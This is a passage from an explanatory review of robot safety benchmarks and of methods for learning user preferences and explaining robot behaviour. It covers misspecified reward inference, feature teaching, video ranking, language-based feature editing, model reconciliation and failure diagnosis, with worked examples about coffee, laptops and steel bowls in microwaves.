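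In all these tests, the benchmark's designers or their raters decide what counts as dangerous. CAPSafe treats pouring wine on a houseplant and leaving a drawer open as hazards, and its microwave rule would reject even an approved foil tray. Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which their raters disagreed, which makes the scores more reliable but excludes the cases where a robot and its user are most likely to differ.

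RoboRisk comes closest to testing a model's knowledge of a particular person, because some of its users mention an allergy. On the real robot arm, Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had said in the previous round that she was allergic to pears. But the user states the important fact outright, and the model can't learn anything by asking, because the researchers answered every request for clarification with the same permission to proceed. A real user could have given new information, such as that the bowl was steel.

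*HomeGuard* (2026) describes a planner that switched on a heater covered by a sweatshirt because the user had asked for the heater. The example shows how a failure can happen, but how often it happens depends on the model, and models change quickly. The ASIMOV-2.0 scores date from September 2025, the strongest model in SafetyALFRED was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the newest in CAPSafe was Gemini 3 Pro. RoboRisk scores Gemini 4 Argon on unsafe instructions, but that score combines the fork in the ceramic bowl with 28 other tasks. Someone choosing a robot today therefore can't look up how often a current model would notice that fork.

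## Learning from a user when the robot lacks the right features

Most people would recognise the hazards in those benchmarks, but a robot also has to learn preferences that only its own user can tell it, such as how far to keep a cup of coffee from her laptop. Users rarely state these preferences in advance. They show the robot how to do the task, or push its arm when it does something they dislike, and the robot has to work out why.

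A robot learns from a user by looking for the reward function that best explains what the user did. If none of the robot's features measures what the user cares about, even the best explanation it can find will be wrong.

### From a movement to a reward

Most of this research assumes that people are *noisily rational*. They usually choose what they prefer but sometimes get it wrong, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability that a person chooses the path $\tau$ is

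$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

Here $R$ is the reward of a path, and the sum covers every path the person could have chosen. The number β (beta) describes how closely she follows the reward. She chooses at random when β is 0 and becomes almost certain to choose the best path as β grows.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry coffee across a desk. A path over the laptop has length 1.0, a path around it has length 1.4, and the user guides the arm around. If length is the robot's only feature, the two rewards are −1.0 and −1.4. With β = 5, the probability of her choice is

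$$\frac{e^{-7}}{e^{-5}+e^{-7}}\approx 0.12.$$

If the robot also has a feature for passing over the laptop, with a penalty of 1, the direct path's reward falls to −2.0. The probability of her choice is then

$$\frac{e^{-7}}{e^{-10}+e^{-7}}\approx 0.95.$$

The robot infers the reward by working backwards from the user's choice. If it initially assigns equal probability to penalties of 0 and 1, one detour raises the probability of a penalty of 1 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or 89%. A second detour raises it to 98%. A real robot compares many more weights and paths. An arm could take too many paths to add them all up, so *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* used a sample of 1,500.

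A push on the arm contains less information than a demonstration because it covers only a moment. The robot therefore bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the user wanted. It then compares the features of the two paths and adjusts its weights. For example, if the bent path stays further from the laptop, the robot increases the penalty for being near the laptop.

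### Low beta as a warning sign

Designers usually fix β in advance. A robot whose only feature is path length then has to treat the detour as an unlikely mistake. If it has other features, it may attribute the detour to one of those instead.

In the 2020 paper on misspecification, the robot estimates β along with the weights. When length is the only feature, the probability of the detour is $1/(1+e^{0.4\beta})$. This is 0.12 at β = 5, 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.50 at β = 0, so the best-fitting β is zero, which means the robot treats the user's choice as random. With the laptop penalty, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.6\beta})$, which keeps rising with β, so the best-fitting β is as high as the designer allows. If β is low for every set of weights, the robot's features probably don't explain what the user did.

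The comparison works only if the scale of the weights stays fixed, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The example keeps the weight on length at 1, and the paper fixes the combined size of all the weights.

The paper illustrates the idea with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot has features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It inferred the right weights and the highest β from a simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup low. It also inferred the right weights from a real person's less tidy demonstration of the same thing, but with a lower β. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the user's body, for which the robot had no feature, the robot assigned about equal probability to all the weights and put most of the probability for β on its lowest values.

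For pushes, the robot needs an estimate within moments, so the paper uses a shortcut. It compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the user's actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest sufficient one, $k$ is the number of directions in which she can push, and λ sets how much she dislikes effort. With $k=2$, $\lambda=1$ and a push of strength 5, the estimate is about 1 if a push of 4.9 would have been enough, and about 0.06 if 3 would have been enough. The lower estimate suggests that most of her effort went into something the robot doesn't measure.

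The robot then scales its learning by the probability $p$ that its features can explain the push:

$$\theta' = \theta-\alpha\,p\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}}-\Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

In this formula, θ is the list of penalties, α is the learning rate and Φ is the total of each feature along a path. Because the researchers told people what to correct, they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. They used this to find out how $p$ depends on the estimate of β.

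In one example, a person pushed the robot's arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly changed its preference about that distance and moved erratically. Estimating β led it to mostly ignore the pushes and move smoothly, which kept it from learning the wrong preference, although the mug still tilted.

The paper suggests that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask, or discard the correction and carry on. Discarding it may be reasonable after an accidental bump, but if the user is trying to protect her laptop, the robot would be ignoring a correction that contains information it lacks.

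### Clumsy users and misleading features

A low β can also come from a clumsy user. Suppose one user guides the arm around the laptop ten times out of ten because she is worried about the coffee. Another doesn't care about the laptop but struggles with the heavy arm, which goes around it five times out of ten. If the robot's only feature is path length, the best-fitting β is zero for both users. β can't be negative in this model, so the estimate doesn't show that the first user prefers the longer path.

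More observations can help if the robot looks at the whole pattern of choices. Suppose it assumes a 10% chance that the user cares about something it doesn't measure. She would take the detour 95% of the time if she does, and 12% of the time by mistake if she doesn't. After one detour, the probability of a missing feature is 47%, and after two it is 87%. But if a clumsy user would take the detour by mistake 40% of the time, two detours raise the probability to less than 40%. The robot therefore has to know how often its user makes mistakes, which is why Bobu and Peng call for better models of human error. They also point out that a robot learning from pushes has to decide after only a few observations.

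A misleading feature is harder to detect. Suppose a bowl stands next to the laptop, so the direct path passes over both. The robot has a feature for the bowl but none for the laptop. A penalty of 1 for passing over the bowl gives the detour a probability of 0.95, as the laptop penalty did. The best-fitting β is high, so the robot has no reason to ask for help. When somebody moves the bowl to the sink, the robot carries the coffee over the laptop.

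Bobu and Peng call this *feature confusion*. The robot can discover it only if the user's corrections are varied enough. Suppose the bowl is now on the longer path, and the user still guides the arm around the laptop and past the bowl. With the bowl penalty, that choice has a probability of about 0.001. No penalty or bonus for the bowl can make both this choice and her earlier one likely, so the best-fitting β falls back to zero.

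Giving the robot a longer list of features makes it less likely that the right one is missing but, as the misspecification paper acknowledges, more likely that a wrong one will fit. Another common warning sign has a similar problem. Designers train several copies of a network and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar input, but if the bowl was beside the laptop in all the training data, the copies may well agree on the wrong explanation.

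### Teaching one feature by moving the arm

Even from a correct warning, the robot learns only that something is missing. It could ask for more demonstrations to learn the new feature, but each one combines the laptop's effect on the path with the effects of everything else. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) instead had the user teach the missing feature separately. Their method, FERL, starts when β falls below a threshold.

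The user gives the robot several *feature traces*. In each one, she moves the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak. For the laptop, she starts with the cup directly above it and moves the cup outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights.

A network then learns to give each arm position a value between 0 and 1. It trains on pairs of positions, using the same formula for noisy comparisons as the video triplets described earlier. Within a trace, each position should have a higher value than any later one. The starting points of all the traces should have about the same value, as should the end points. A few traces can train the network because each one yields many pairs. A trace with 21 positions yields 210 pairs, so ten traces yield 2,100, plus 90 from matching the starts and ends.

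The new feature starts with a weight of zero, which the robot updates using the push that it couldn't explain before. Suppose the planned path has a total laptop value of 6 and the pushed path has a total of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5, and the robot plans a new path that takes this penalty into account.

Bobu and colleagues first tested FERL by having an expert teach a real seven-jointed arm six features, including keeping a cup upright, staying out of a person's space and not passing between two objects. They collected 20 traces for each of four features and 40 for each of the two harder ones. They then compared the learned values with the correct ones at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. In another study, non-experts taught a simulated robot. The researchers report that rewards learned with FERL worked better in new situations than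 those learned from full demonstrations, and required much less human input.

That advantage depends on good teaching. In later work, the benefit of teaching features one at a time shrank or disappeared when many of the features were noisy. The experts also had to simplify the problem. When the network received both positions and orientations, it learned spurious correlations, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. Someone therefore had to know in advance that the laptop feature concerns position and the upright-cup feature concerns orientation.

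FERL also inherits the weaknesses of its trigger. A clumsy push can start an unnecessary lesson, and if the bowl explains the user's correction, the lesson never starts. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds a version without the trigger, in which the user teaches all the features before demonstrating the task. She must therefore think of the laptop before the robot endangers it.

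Traces suit features that change as the arm moves. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be harder to give good traces for features like slowing down near objects. Fragility would be harder still, because moving the arm does not make a bag of eggs any less fragile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that traces can only supplement other feedback. Traces teach the robot what "near the laptop" means, but the robot needs a push or a demonstration to learn whether being near the laptop is good or bad.

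### Ranking videos

In RAPL, the method based on video comparisons that Tian and colleagues used for the bag of chips, the user only ranks videos of the robot by how well it did. She doesn't have to identify a feature.

RAPL starts with a vision network already trained on a large collection of photographs. It then uses the user's rankings to adjust the network until videos that she ranks close together are also close in the robot's representation. In the original simulations, this training changed only the network's last layer.

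The method then needs a reward. It compares a video of the robot with a video of the task done well, using *optimal transport*, a way of matching the frames of the two videos at the lowest total cost. Frames with similar representations are cheap to match. The reward for the robot's frame at time $t$ is

$$r_t=-\sum_{t'}c_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

where $c_{t,t'}$ is the difference between that frame and frame $t'$ of the good video, and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is how strongly the method matches them. The robot scores well if its movement resembles the good one in the respects that the rankings made important. Colour, for instance, should matter little if the user ignored it.

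The results in the 2023 paper all come from experiments with a simulated user. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together because the user preferred that to moving them one at a time. With 150 comparisons, Tian and colleagues' robot succeeded about 70% of the time, similar to a robot trained on the true reward, while the alternatives succeeded about 10% of the time or less. Their robot's success rate was about 65% with 100 comparisons, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

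The representation RAPL learned from videos of one make of arm also produced useful rewards for another make, without new rankings. This could spare a user from starting again when she replaces her robot. In all these simulations, however, the policy received the exact positions of the objects, and only the reward came from images. The experiments therefore tested whether RAPL can score behaviour, not whether a robot can act well from camera images.

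The 2024 follow-up used a real robot arm and rankings from a real person. Besides the bag of chips, the robot had to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, and to place a fork in a bowl without touching the tines or dropping it from too high. As before, RAPL used 20 human rankings to generate 200 more. The table shows how often the user approved of the result.

| Training after the first demonstrations | Cup | Fork |
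|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Standard method, 20 human rankings | 30% | 10% |
| Standard method, 60 human rankings | 70% | 40% |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 80% | 50% |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 70% | 70% |

RAPL clearly did better than the standard method when both used the same 20 rankings. Tian and colleagues tested each policy in 15 set-ups, so RAPL's lead over the standard method with 60 rankings is only one or two attempts. For the fork, the automatically generated rankings were apparently worse than human ones, and the robot still failed about half the time.

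A user also can't easily check what the robot has learned. If the cup's handle points left in every video she ranks, the robot may learn to grip the handle or to grip the left side. Her rankings alone wouldn't distinguish the two, just as the detour didn't distinguish the laptop from the bowl.

### Correcting features in words

Telling the robot "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" immediately identifies the laptop and gives the reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses such sentences to edit the robot's features. Its method, FLEX, keeps FERL's division between finding the features and learning their weights. It gets the features from language and learns the weights from demonstrations.

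Earlier language-based methods each make one kind of edit to the robot's features. ALGAE (2024) adds features, another 2024 method removes them, and GIFT (2026) widens their scope. FLEX makes all three kinds of edit. After each correction, it gives a language model a description of the scene, the user's sentence and the current list of features, and the model makes the edits in a fixed order.

- **Add:** The model judges whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes a short program to calculate it.
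- **Generalize:** The model writes down the intent behind the correction, for example to protect electronics from spills. It then checks each feature against that intent and may replace "laptop" with "electronic device".
- **Mask:** The model goes through the features one at a time and removes any that don't matter for the task, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

Adding comes first so that the model can widen a new feature immediately, and masking comes last so that it evaluates each feature in its final form.

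The first experiment used simulated demonstrations on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. In the kitchen version, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the robot was supposed to avoid hot appliances and ignore the fridge. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 means the worst. The table shows four of the seven kinds of scenario.

| Method | Add needed | Generalize needed | Mask needed | All three needed |
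|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add only (ALGAE) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| List everything, then mask | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One request for a new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed the scenarios around FLEX's three edits, so methods that make only one kind of edit were bound to do poorly. The comparison with a single request to the language model is more informative, because that method could make any edit. It scored 0.99 in one scenario but only 0.64 in the simplest. Breaking the job into steps evidently made the language model more reliable, but all the experiments used GPT-4o, and a newer model might benefit less from this.

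The researchers also tested each edit separately in 105 trials. The model made mistakes in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalizing and 3.8% for masking. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six will have a mistake in at least one of the three edits. The paths were better than this suggests, probably because some mistakes don't change the path.

To generalize, the robot must already know the properties of objects. In one test scene, the description lists the laptop as rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone as lightweight, metal and electronic. Both "metal" and "electronic" fit the two devices, so the language model has to use common sense to choose "electronic". If it chose "metal", the robot would protect the phone, but it would also avoid steel bowls and fail to avoid a plastic keyboard. On a real robot, the perception system would have to supply the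 list of properties, and it might leave out the one that matters.

FLEX instructs the language model to calculate a widened feature as an average over all matching objects, which could also cause problems. In the earlier example, the penalty for passing over the laptop was 1, which outweighed the 0.4 penalty for extra length. If the desk has three electronic devices and the path crosses only one, the average penalty is about 0.33. The direct path is then better, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop again unless new demonstrations raise the feature's weight.

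### Corrections from real people

Twelve people took part in a study of FLEX, five of them with little or no experience of robots. Each participant used three methods and typed five corrections per method. The tasks were to carry coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, and a bowling ball past fragile objects.

Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding what they wanted and leaving other behaviour intact. Between FLEX and the method that lists everything and then masks, only the difference in understanding was clearly significant. FLEX got the highest average rating for ease of use, but with 12 participants that difference could be due to chance.

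The participants gave real corrections, but the researchers assigned the preference for each task. Participants watched the robot's current path next to the ideal one, which a user at home would not have, and described what to change. The robot they saw was simulated, because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. In a separate test, the researchers combined the participants' sentences with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. Nobody has yet shown FLEX learning from a user while she works with a physical robot.

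### Right behaviour, wrong representation

The paper uses a sequence of five scenes to show how a robot can behave correctly for the wrong reason. The user wants to keep coffee away from all her electronics, but the first scene contains only a bowl. She mistakenly thinks the bowl matters and tells the robot to go near it, so the robot adds a feature for the bowl. In the second scene a laptop appears, and she tells the robot not to spill on it. In the third, the bowl and the laptop overlap, the two features pull the arm in opposite directions, and she tells the robot to ignore the bowl.

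In the fourth scene, a phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot has a feature for the laptop but none for the phone, though its path around the laptop also goes around the phone. The user sees the robot avoid both and says "Good". In the fifth scene, the laptop is gone, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone.

Estimating β wouldn't have revealed the problem in the fourth scene. If the user had guided the arm herself, the laptop feature would have explained her path well, and the best-fitting β would have been high. Watching the robot wouldn't have revealed the problem either. She could have found it by reading the list of features or by testing the robot with the phone alone.

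FLEX's generalize step can prevent this failure by turning "laptop" into "electronic device" before the phone appears. In simulation, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it through all five scenes, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. But the generalization is a guess. If the user's phone is waterproof and she cares only about her laptop, the robot will take needless detours around the phone, and she may never learn why.

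### What the user has to do

Typing a sentence takes the user the least work. Participants in the FLEX study typed 15 corrections in a one-hour session that included a ten-minute tutorial, so each correction took at most about three and a half minutes, including time spent watching the robot and filling in questionnaires. Rankings took much longer because each task needed its own set, and a set of 20 would take around 50 minutes at the earlier rate of about 200 per eight-hour day.

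Each feature trace may be quick to give, but the expert supplied 20 to 40 per feature. The user also has to hold and move the arm, which would rule out many of the people who most need a wheelchair-mounted arm. They could still rank videos or speak to the robot.

These figures don't include the demonstrations FLEX needs to set the weights, which in its experiments came from a program or from experts. FLEX also ignores any information about weights in the user's words. If she says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature and learns nothing about how much further to stay. One push on the arm might supply the missing weight, since FLEX can work with other reward-learning methods, but the researchers didn't test this.

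The methods also differ in what the user has to understand. To give a trace, she has to know which feature is missing and be able to show it by moving the arm. To correct the robot in words, she has to say what is wrong. To rank videos, she only has to recognise good behaviour, so ranking may suit preferences that are hard to describe, such as how gently to set down a fork.

Unusual preferences are especially hard to teach through language. The FLEX paper says the language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but breaks down for personal or surprising ones. If a user says "Don't squash that bag, I reuse them", she might mean paper bags, all bags or everything she keeps by the door, and the model has to guess. But it would write its guess into a list that she can read and correct, which she wouldn't have if she taught the same preference by ranking videos.

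## What users wrongly assume the robot knows, and how explanations correct it

The user with the steel bowl didn't mention metal because she wrongly assumed the robot already had a rule about it. If she had known it didn't, she could have moved the soup to a glass bowl herself. Correcting users' beliefs about a robot can therefore prevent harm even if the robot learns nothing.

### Why people expect too much

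People make sense of unfamiliar things by comparing them with familiar ones, which psychologists call *analogical transfer*. *How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022) describes a review that applied this idea to 35 papers on people teaching robots. Serena Booth of MIT, who led the review, gives the example of a robot arm that resembles a human arm. People expect it to move like one and get confused when it doesn't. The same habit probably affects what they think a robot knows. Most adults who can heat soup in a microwave also know not to put metal in it, so a user may assume the same of a robot that can heat soup. But a robot can have either the skill or the knowledge without the other.

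People also assume that robots learn the way humans do. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of coloured shapes. Participants wrote down what they meant to teach, and a language model compared this with what the robot had learned. Feedback based on this comparison led to significantly better teaching than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback, and it reduced misconceptions.

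Richter and colleagues' measure of the mismatch is

$$S = 1-\frac{\text{concepts both intended and learned}}{\text{concepts learned}}$$

and a lesson that teaches nothing scores 1. In one of their examples, the user wants to teach different shapes and different colours, but the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives this a score of 0.5, although the printed formula gives 0, a perfect match. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5. The difference matters here because the printed formula ignores anything the user wrongly thinks she has taught, as long as the robot has learned something else she intended.

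A robot's words also influence what people believe about it. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues (2024) had museum visitors arrange objects on shelves while Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, recorded the objects' positions. The researchers analysed interviews with 24 participants. When asked how the robot had learned the positions, 12 mentioned scanning, which was the robot's own word for it. Three mentioned seeing or eyes, and two mentioned the text on the objects. The study didn't compare Pepper with a less human-like robot, so it can't show how much Pepper's form and voice contributed to these beliefs.

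Even a fluent, correct answer can mislead users about what a robot will do. In the SafetyALFRED tests, models often identified a hazard when asked but did not act on it while doing a task. A user who asks such a robot whether metal is safe in a microwave may well get the right answer, and would then have little reason to check whether the bowl it heats is metal.

### Model reconciliation

When a robot does something unexpected, it can explain itself. But an explanation based only on the robot's own model of the current situation, the goal and how its actions work helps only people who share that model. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should instead find the differences between its model and the user's, and explain the ones that make its plan look wrong. They called this *model reconciliation*.

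Let $M^R$ be the robot's model and $M^H$ the user's model as the robot estimates it. $C(\pi,M)$ is the cost of a plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, and $C^*_M$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot chooses a plan that is cheapest in $M^R$. The plan puzzles the user if

$$C(\pi,M^H) > C^*_{M^H},$$

because she can think of a cheaper one. An explanation is a set of changes to $M^H$ that produces an updated model $\hat M$. It is *complete* if the robot's plan is now the cheapest by her reckoning too:

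$$C(\pi,\hat M)=C^*_{\hat M}.$$

The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines $M^H$ more precisely as the user's estimate of the robot's model. This estimate may differ from her own view of the world, since she can know about metal and still be wrong about whether the robot does.

In the robot's action model, switching on the microwave has three preconditions: the door is closed, there is no metal inside, and the gripper is empty. The user knows the first two but not the third. Suppose the robot has identified the bowl as steel, while the user thinks it is pottery and assumes the robot does too.

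The microwave door is open, and each step costs 1. The user expects four steps: pick up the bowl, put it in the microwave, close the door and switch on the microwave. The robot's plan has seven, because it also pours the soup into a glass bowl, puts the steel bowl down and picks up the glass one. The robot's model differs from the user's in two ways, so the robot has four options.

| What the robot tells her | Cheapest plan she can think of | Does the seven-step plan make sense to her? |
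|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 steps | No |
| "My gripper must be empty" | 4 steps | No |
| "The bowl is steel" | 7 steps | Yes |
| Both | 7 steps | Yes |

In both plans, the gripper is empty when the robot switches on the microwave, so that precondition doesn't explain the extra steps. "The bowl is steel" is the smallest complete explanation. A simpler method that reports only differences about the actions in the plan would wrongly give her the gripper precondition and leave out the steel, because the bowl's material is a fact about the situation and not part of any action.

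The robot could also avoid having to explain by doing what the user expects, which researchers call *explicable* planning. That can be sensible when the expected plan is only a little slower, but here the robot would have to put the steel bowl in the microwave.

### How much to explain

Chakraborti and colleagues' program finds the smallest complete explanation by correcting items in the user's model, first one at a time and then in combination, until the robot's plan is optimal in that model. They tested it on standard planning problems, creating the user's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from a copy of the robot's. When the models differed in ten places, the smallest complete explanation had two or three items in a block-stacking problem and one or two in a rover problem. In a delivery problem with five differences, it had four or five items, so it left out one difference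 at most.

The search also slows down as the number of differences grows. For the hardest block-stacking problem, it took about 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A household robot could have far more than ten differences with its user, although faster computers and approximate methods would shorten the search.

The smallest explanation may not be the most useful. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several explanations can be equally small, and users don't value them equally. If the steel bowl were also too wide for the microwave, "it's steel" and "it doesn't fit" would each justify using the glass bowl instead, but only the first would stop the user from microwaving a smaller steel bowl later.

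A short explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving, or it may topple. Its "tuck" action does both. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm, and "I have to tuck my arm before moving" is enough to explain it. But if she later learns that the robot must also crouch, she will expect a separate crouching step and find the same plan puzzling again. A longer explanation, that moving requires crouching and that tucking includes it, prevents this.

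People adjust the length of their own explanations in a similar way. In a second paper with the main title *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had students take the robot's role in a mock search-and-rescue mission. Each explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on it. The 12 students who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference. The 10 who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. However, participants were less sure that map changes were sufficient than that they were necessary, and many added written comments. The maps were small and nobody was in a hurry, so a household user who is short of time may have less patience for a full list.

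### If the robot is the one missing the rule

In the original soup example, the user knows that metal must not go in the microwave, and the robot doesn't. The 2017 version of model reconciliation changes only the user's model, and each change brings it closer to the robot's. If the user asks why the robot is putting a steel bowl in the microwave, the smallest complete explanation removes "no metal inside" from her list of preconditions.

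The robot can give the user an accurate and useful warning by saying "I have no rule about metal in microwaves." If it instead says "Microwaves don't need to be free of metal," a trusting user might believe this false claim. Chakraborti and colleagues require explanations to agree with the robot's model, which prevents the robot from misreporting its model but not from repeating the model's mistakes. They mention that the user could dispute an explanation and get the model changed, but their method doesn't include this.

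*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for updating both the user's and the robot's models. Each starts with a list of facts, which may be incomplete. A conversation starts when the user interrupts, or when she does something the robot didn't expect and it asks her why. A language model uses what she says to identify whether she or the robot is missing information and which facts to add. If the robot's list changes, a second language model updates the robot's action model. The robot explains any change to either list, then asks the user to repeat the explanation to check that she understood.

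The aim is for each to predict the other's behaviour:

$$\min\; d(\pi^{H(R)},\pi^R)+d(\pi^{R(H)},\pi^H)$$

Here $\pi^R$ is what the robot will do, $\pi^{H(R)}$ is what the user expects it to do, and $d$ measures how much they differ. The second term compares what the user will do with what the robot expects her to do. The conversation ends when both differences are small enough.

Suppose the robot knows that the bowl is steel but doesn't know the rule about metal, while the user knows the rule but hasn't looked closely at the bowl. Neither can see the danger alone. Moorman and colleagues measure progress by counting the facts that would have to change to make the robot's list of facts match the user's. That number is two at the start and zero once each has told the other what they know. Agreement isn't enough, though, because if neither knew that the bowl was steel, they could predict each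 other perfectly and still start a fire.

The proposal covers only beliefs that are correct but incomplete. If a user wrongly thinks the bowl is pottery, adding that belief to the robot's list would create a contradiction. The paper also describes a user study based on hosting a dinner party, but gives no results.

### The wheelchair arm

Besch and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center cite this proposal and built a related system for their wheelchair-mounted arm. Earlier methods assumed that the robot had a full model of its user, which would take her a long time to provide. The new system works out the relevant part of that model from her question. If she asks why the arm can't grasp the greenish cup, she evidently believes that there is a greenish cup and that the arm can grasp it.

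Differences between the user's and the robot's representations can be divided by whether they concern objects or actions, and by whether they concern the robot's general knowledge or the current scene. This gives four kinds of divergence, and false divergence is a fifth case.

| Kind of divergence | The user asks why the arm can't... | Explanation | Can she fix it herself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, general | Grasp the pineapple | The robot's database has no pineapple | Usually not |
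| Object, current scene | Grasp the purple mug | The robot hasn't found one in the scene | Yes |
| Action, general | Cut the apple | The robot has no training in cutting | Usually not |
| Action, current scene | Pour into the green mug | The arm must first be holding a container | Yes, if the robot is wrong about this |
| False divergence | Grasp the apple | It can | Nothing to fix, unless she means another object |

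A language model extracts the action and object from her question. It then searches the robot's records in four steps and stops at the first one that explains the problem.

1. It looks for the object in the general database. If there is no match, the robot doesn't know this type of object.
2. It looks for the action among those the robot can do now. If it is there, the divergence is false.
3. It looks for the object in the world model of the scene. If it is missing, the robot hasn't detected it.
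4. It looks for the action among those with unmet preconditions. If it is there, the robot names the missing precondition, and otherwise it says that it can't do this action.

The user can accept the explanation or contradict it. If she insists that an object is there, a vision-language model searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If the search finds no match, or moving doesn't help, the system adds the object to the world model anyway, and the user steers the gripper to the object to record its position. If she contradicts a precondition, for example with "But the microwave is open!", the system changes that entry and updates the list of possible actions.

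The researchers tried two sequences of questions on the real arm, acting as the users themselves. The robot explained every problem correctly, and after their corrections it could grasp the cup and thermos bottle it had previously refused to pick up. They then tested 40 recorded situations on a digital copy of the robot, running each three times.

| Task | Situations | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot hasn't found an object | 13 | 100% |
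| Explain an unmet precondition | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to recover when an object is missing | 16 | 78.1% |

Many of the errors in explaining preconditions came from odd names in the robot's records. The kitchen cabinet was listed under an IKEA product name, "bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of such terms, accuracy rose to 92.4%. There were only 33 runs, so the gain amounts to four or five more correct answers, but the cause is plausible and the fix is easy.

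Besch and colleagues also gave the same vision-language model the camera image and the question without the robot's records, and it did considerably worse on all three tasks. This is good evidence that an AI model can't reliably explain a robot's behaviour from an image of the scene alone, however convincing the explanation sounds. The comparison doesn't show whether the four search steps themselves helped, because nobody tested a model that received all the records at once. One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers. Their grades agreed closely, but neither grader was independent, and no users took part.

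The system would be less useful for the bag and the microwave. If the user says "But the bag is empty!", the robot can update its records only if they include whether a bag is empty or passable, and an occupancy map doesn't record that. The system also responds to questions about why the robot *can't* do something, but the robot with the steel bowl can do everything the user asked, so she has no reason to ask until she sees sparks.

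### When a mistaken user corrects the robot

Besch and colleagues do not describe any check on a user's claim about a precondition, and their system can add an object that the vision-language model failed to find. Steering the gripper to the object gives some protection, because the user would notice if nothing was there. She would get no such warning if she told the robot that a steel bowl was pottery.

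Suppose the user correctly judges whether a bowl is metal 95% of the time, the robot does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the robot is wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and only the user is wrong in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so they disagree in 14% of cases. The user is wrong in 4.5 / 14, or about 32%, of these disagreements, even though she is more reliable than the robot.

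Whether the robot should give way depends on what a mistake would cost. If it wrongly accepts that a drawer is closed, it pulls at an open drawer and can try again. If heating a metal bowl has a cost of 100 and pouring the soup into a glass bowl costs 1, accepting her word about the bowl has an expected cost of 32, so the robot should pour. It could also record her claim next to its own observation instead of replacing one with the other, and ask her to tap the bowl or hold a magnet to it. (The magnet settles the matter only if it sticks, because some stainless steel isn't magnetic.)

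### Finding out why a robot failed

The wheelchair arm keeps records that a program can search. A robot that goes straight from images to movements has no such records, so its user has to work out from its behaviour what went wrong. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) presents DFA, a method to help users do this, which is the diagnostic framework from Peng's thesis.

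In their example, a robot sent to get a mug crashes into a coffee table. The user might blame the table, but the real cause is that the mug is glass and the robot had trained only with ceramic and metal ones. To find the cause, DFA first asks her to demonstrate the task once. It then edits the image of the scene, changing things like the colour or material of an object, until the robot's movements match hers. It looks for the smallest such edit:

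$$\min\ (\text{number of concepts changed}) \quad\text{such that}\quad |a_t^{\text{edited}}-a_t^{\text{user}}|<\epsilon \ \text{ at every moment } t$$

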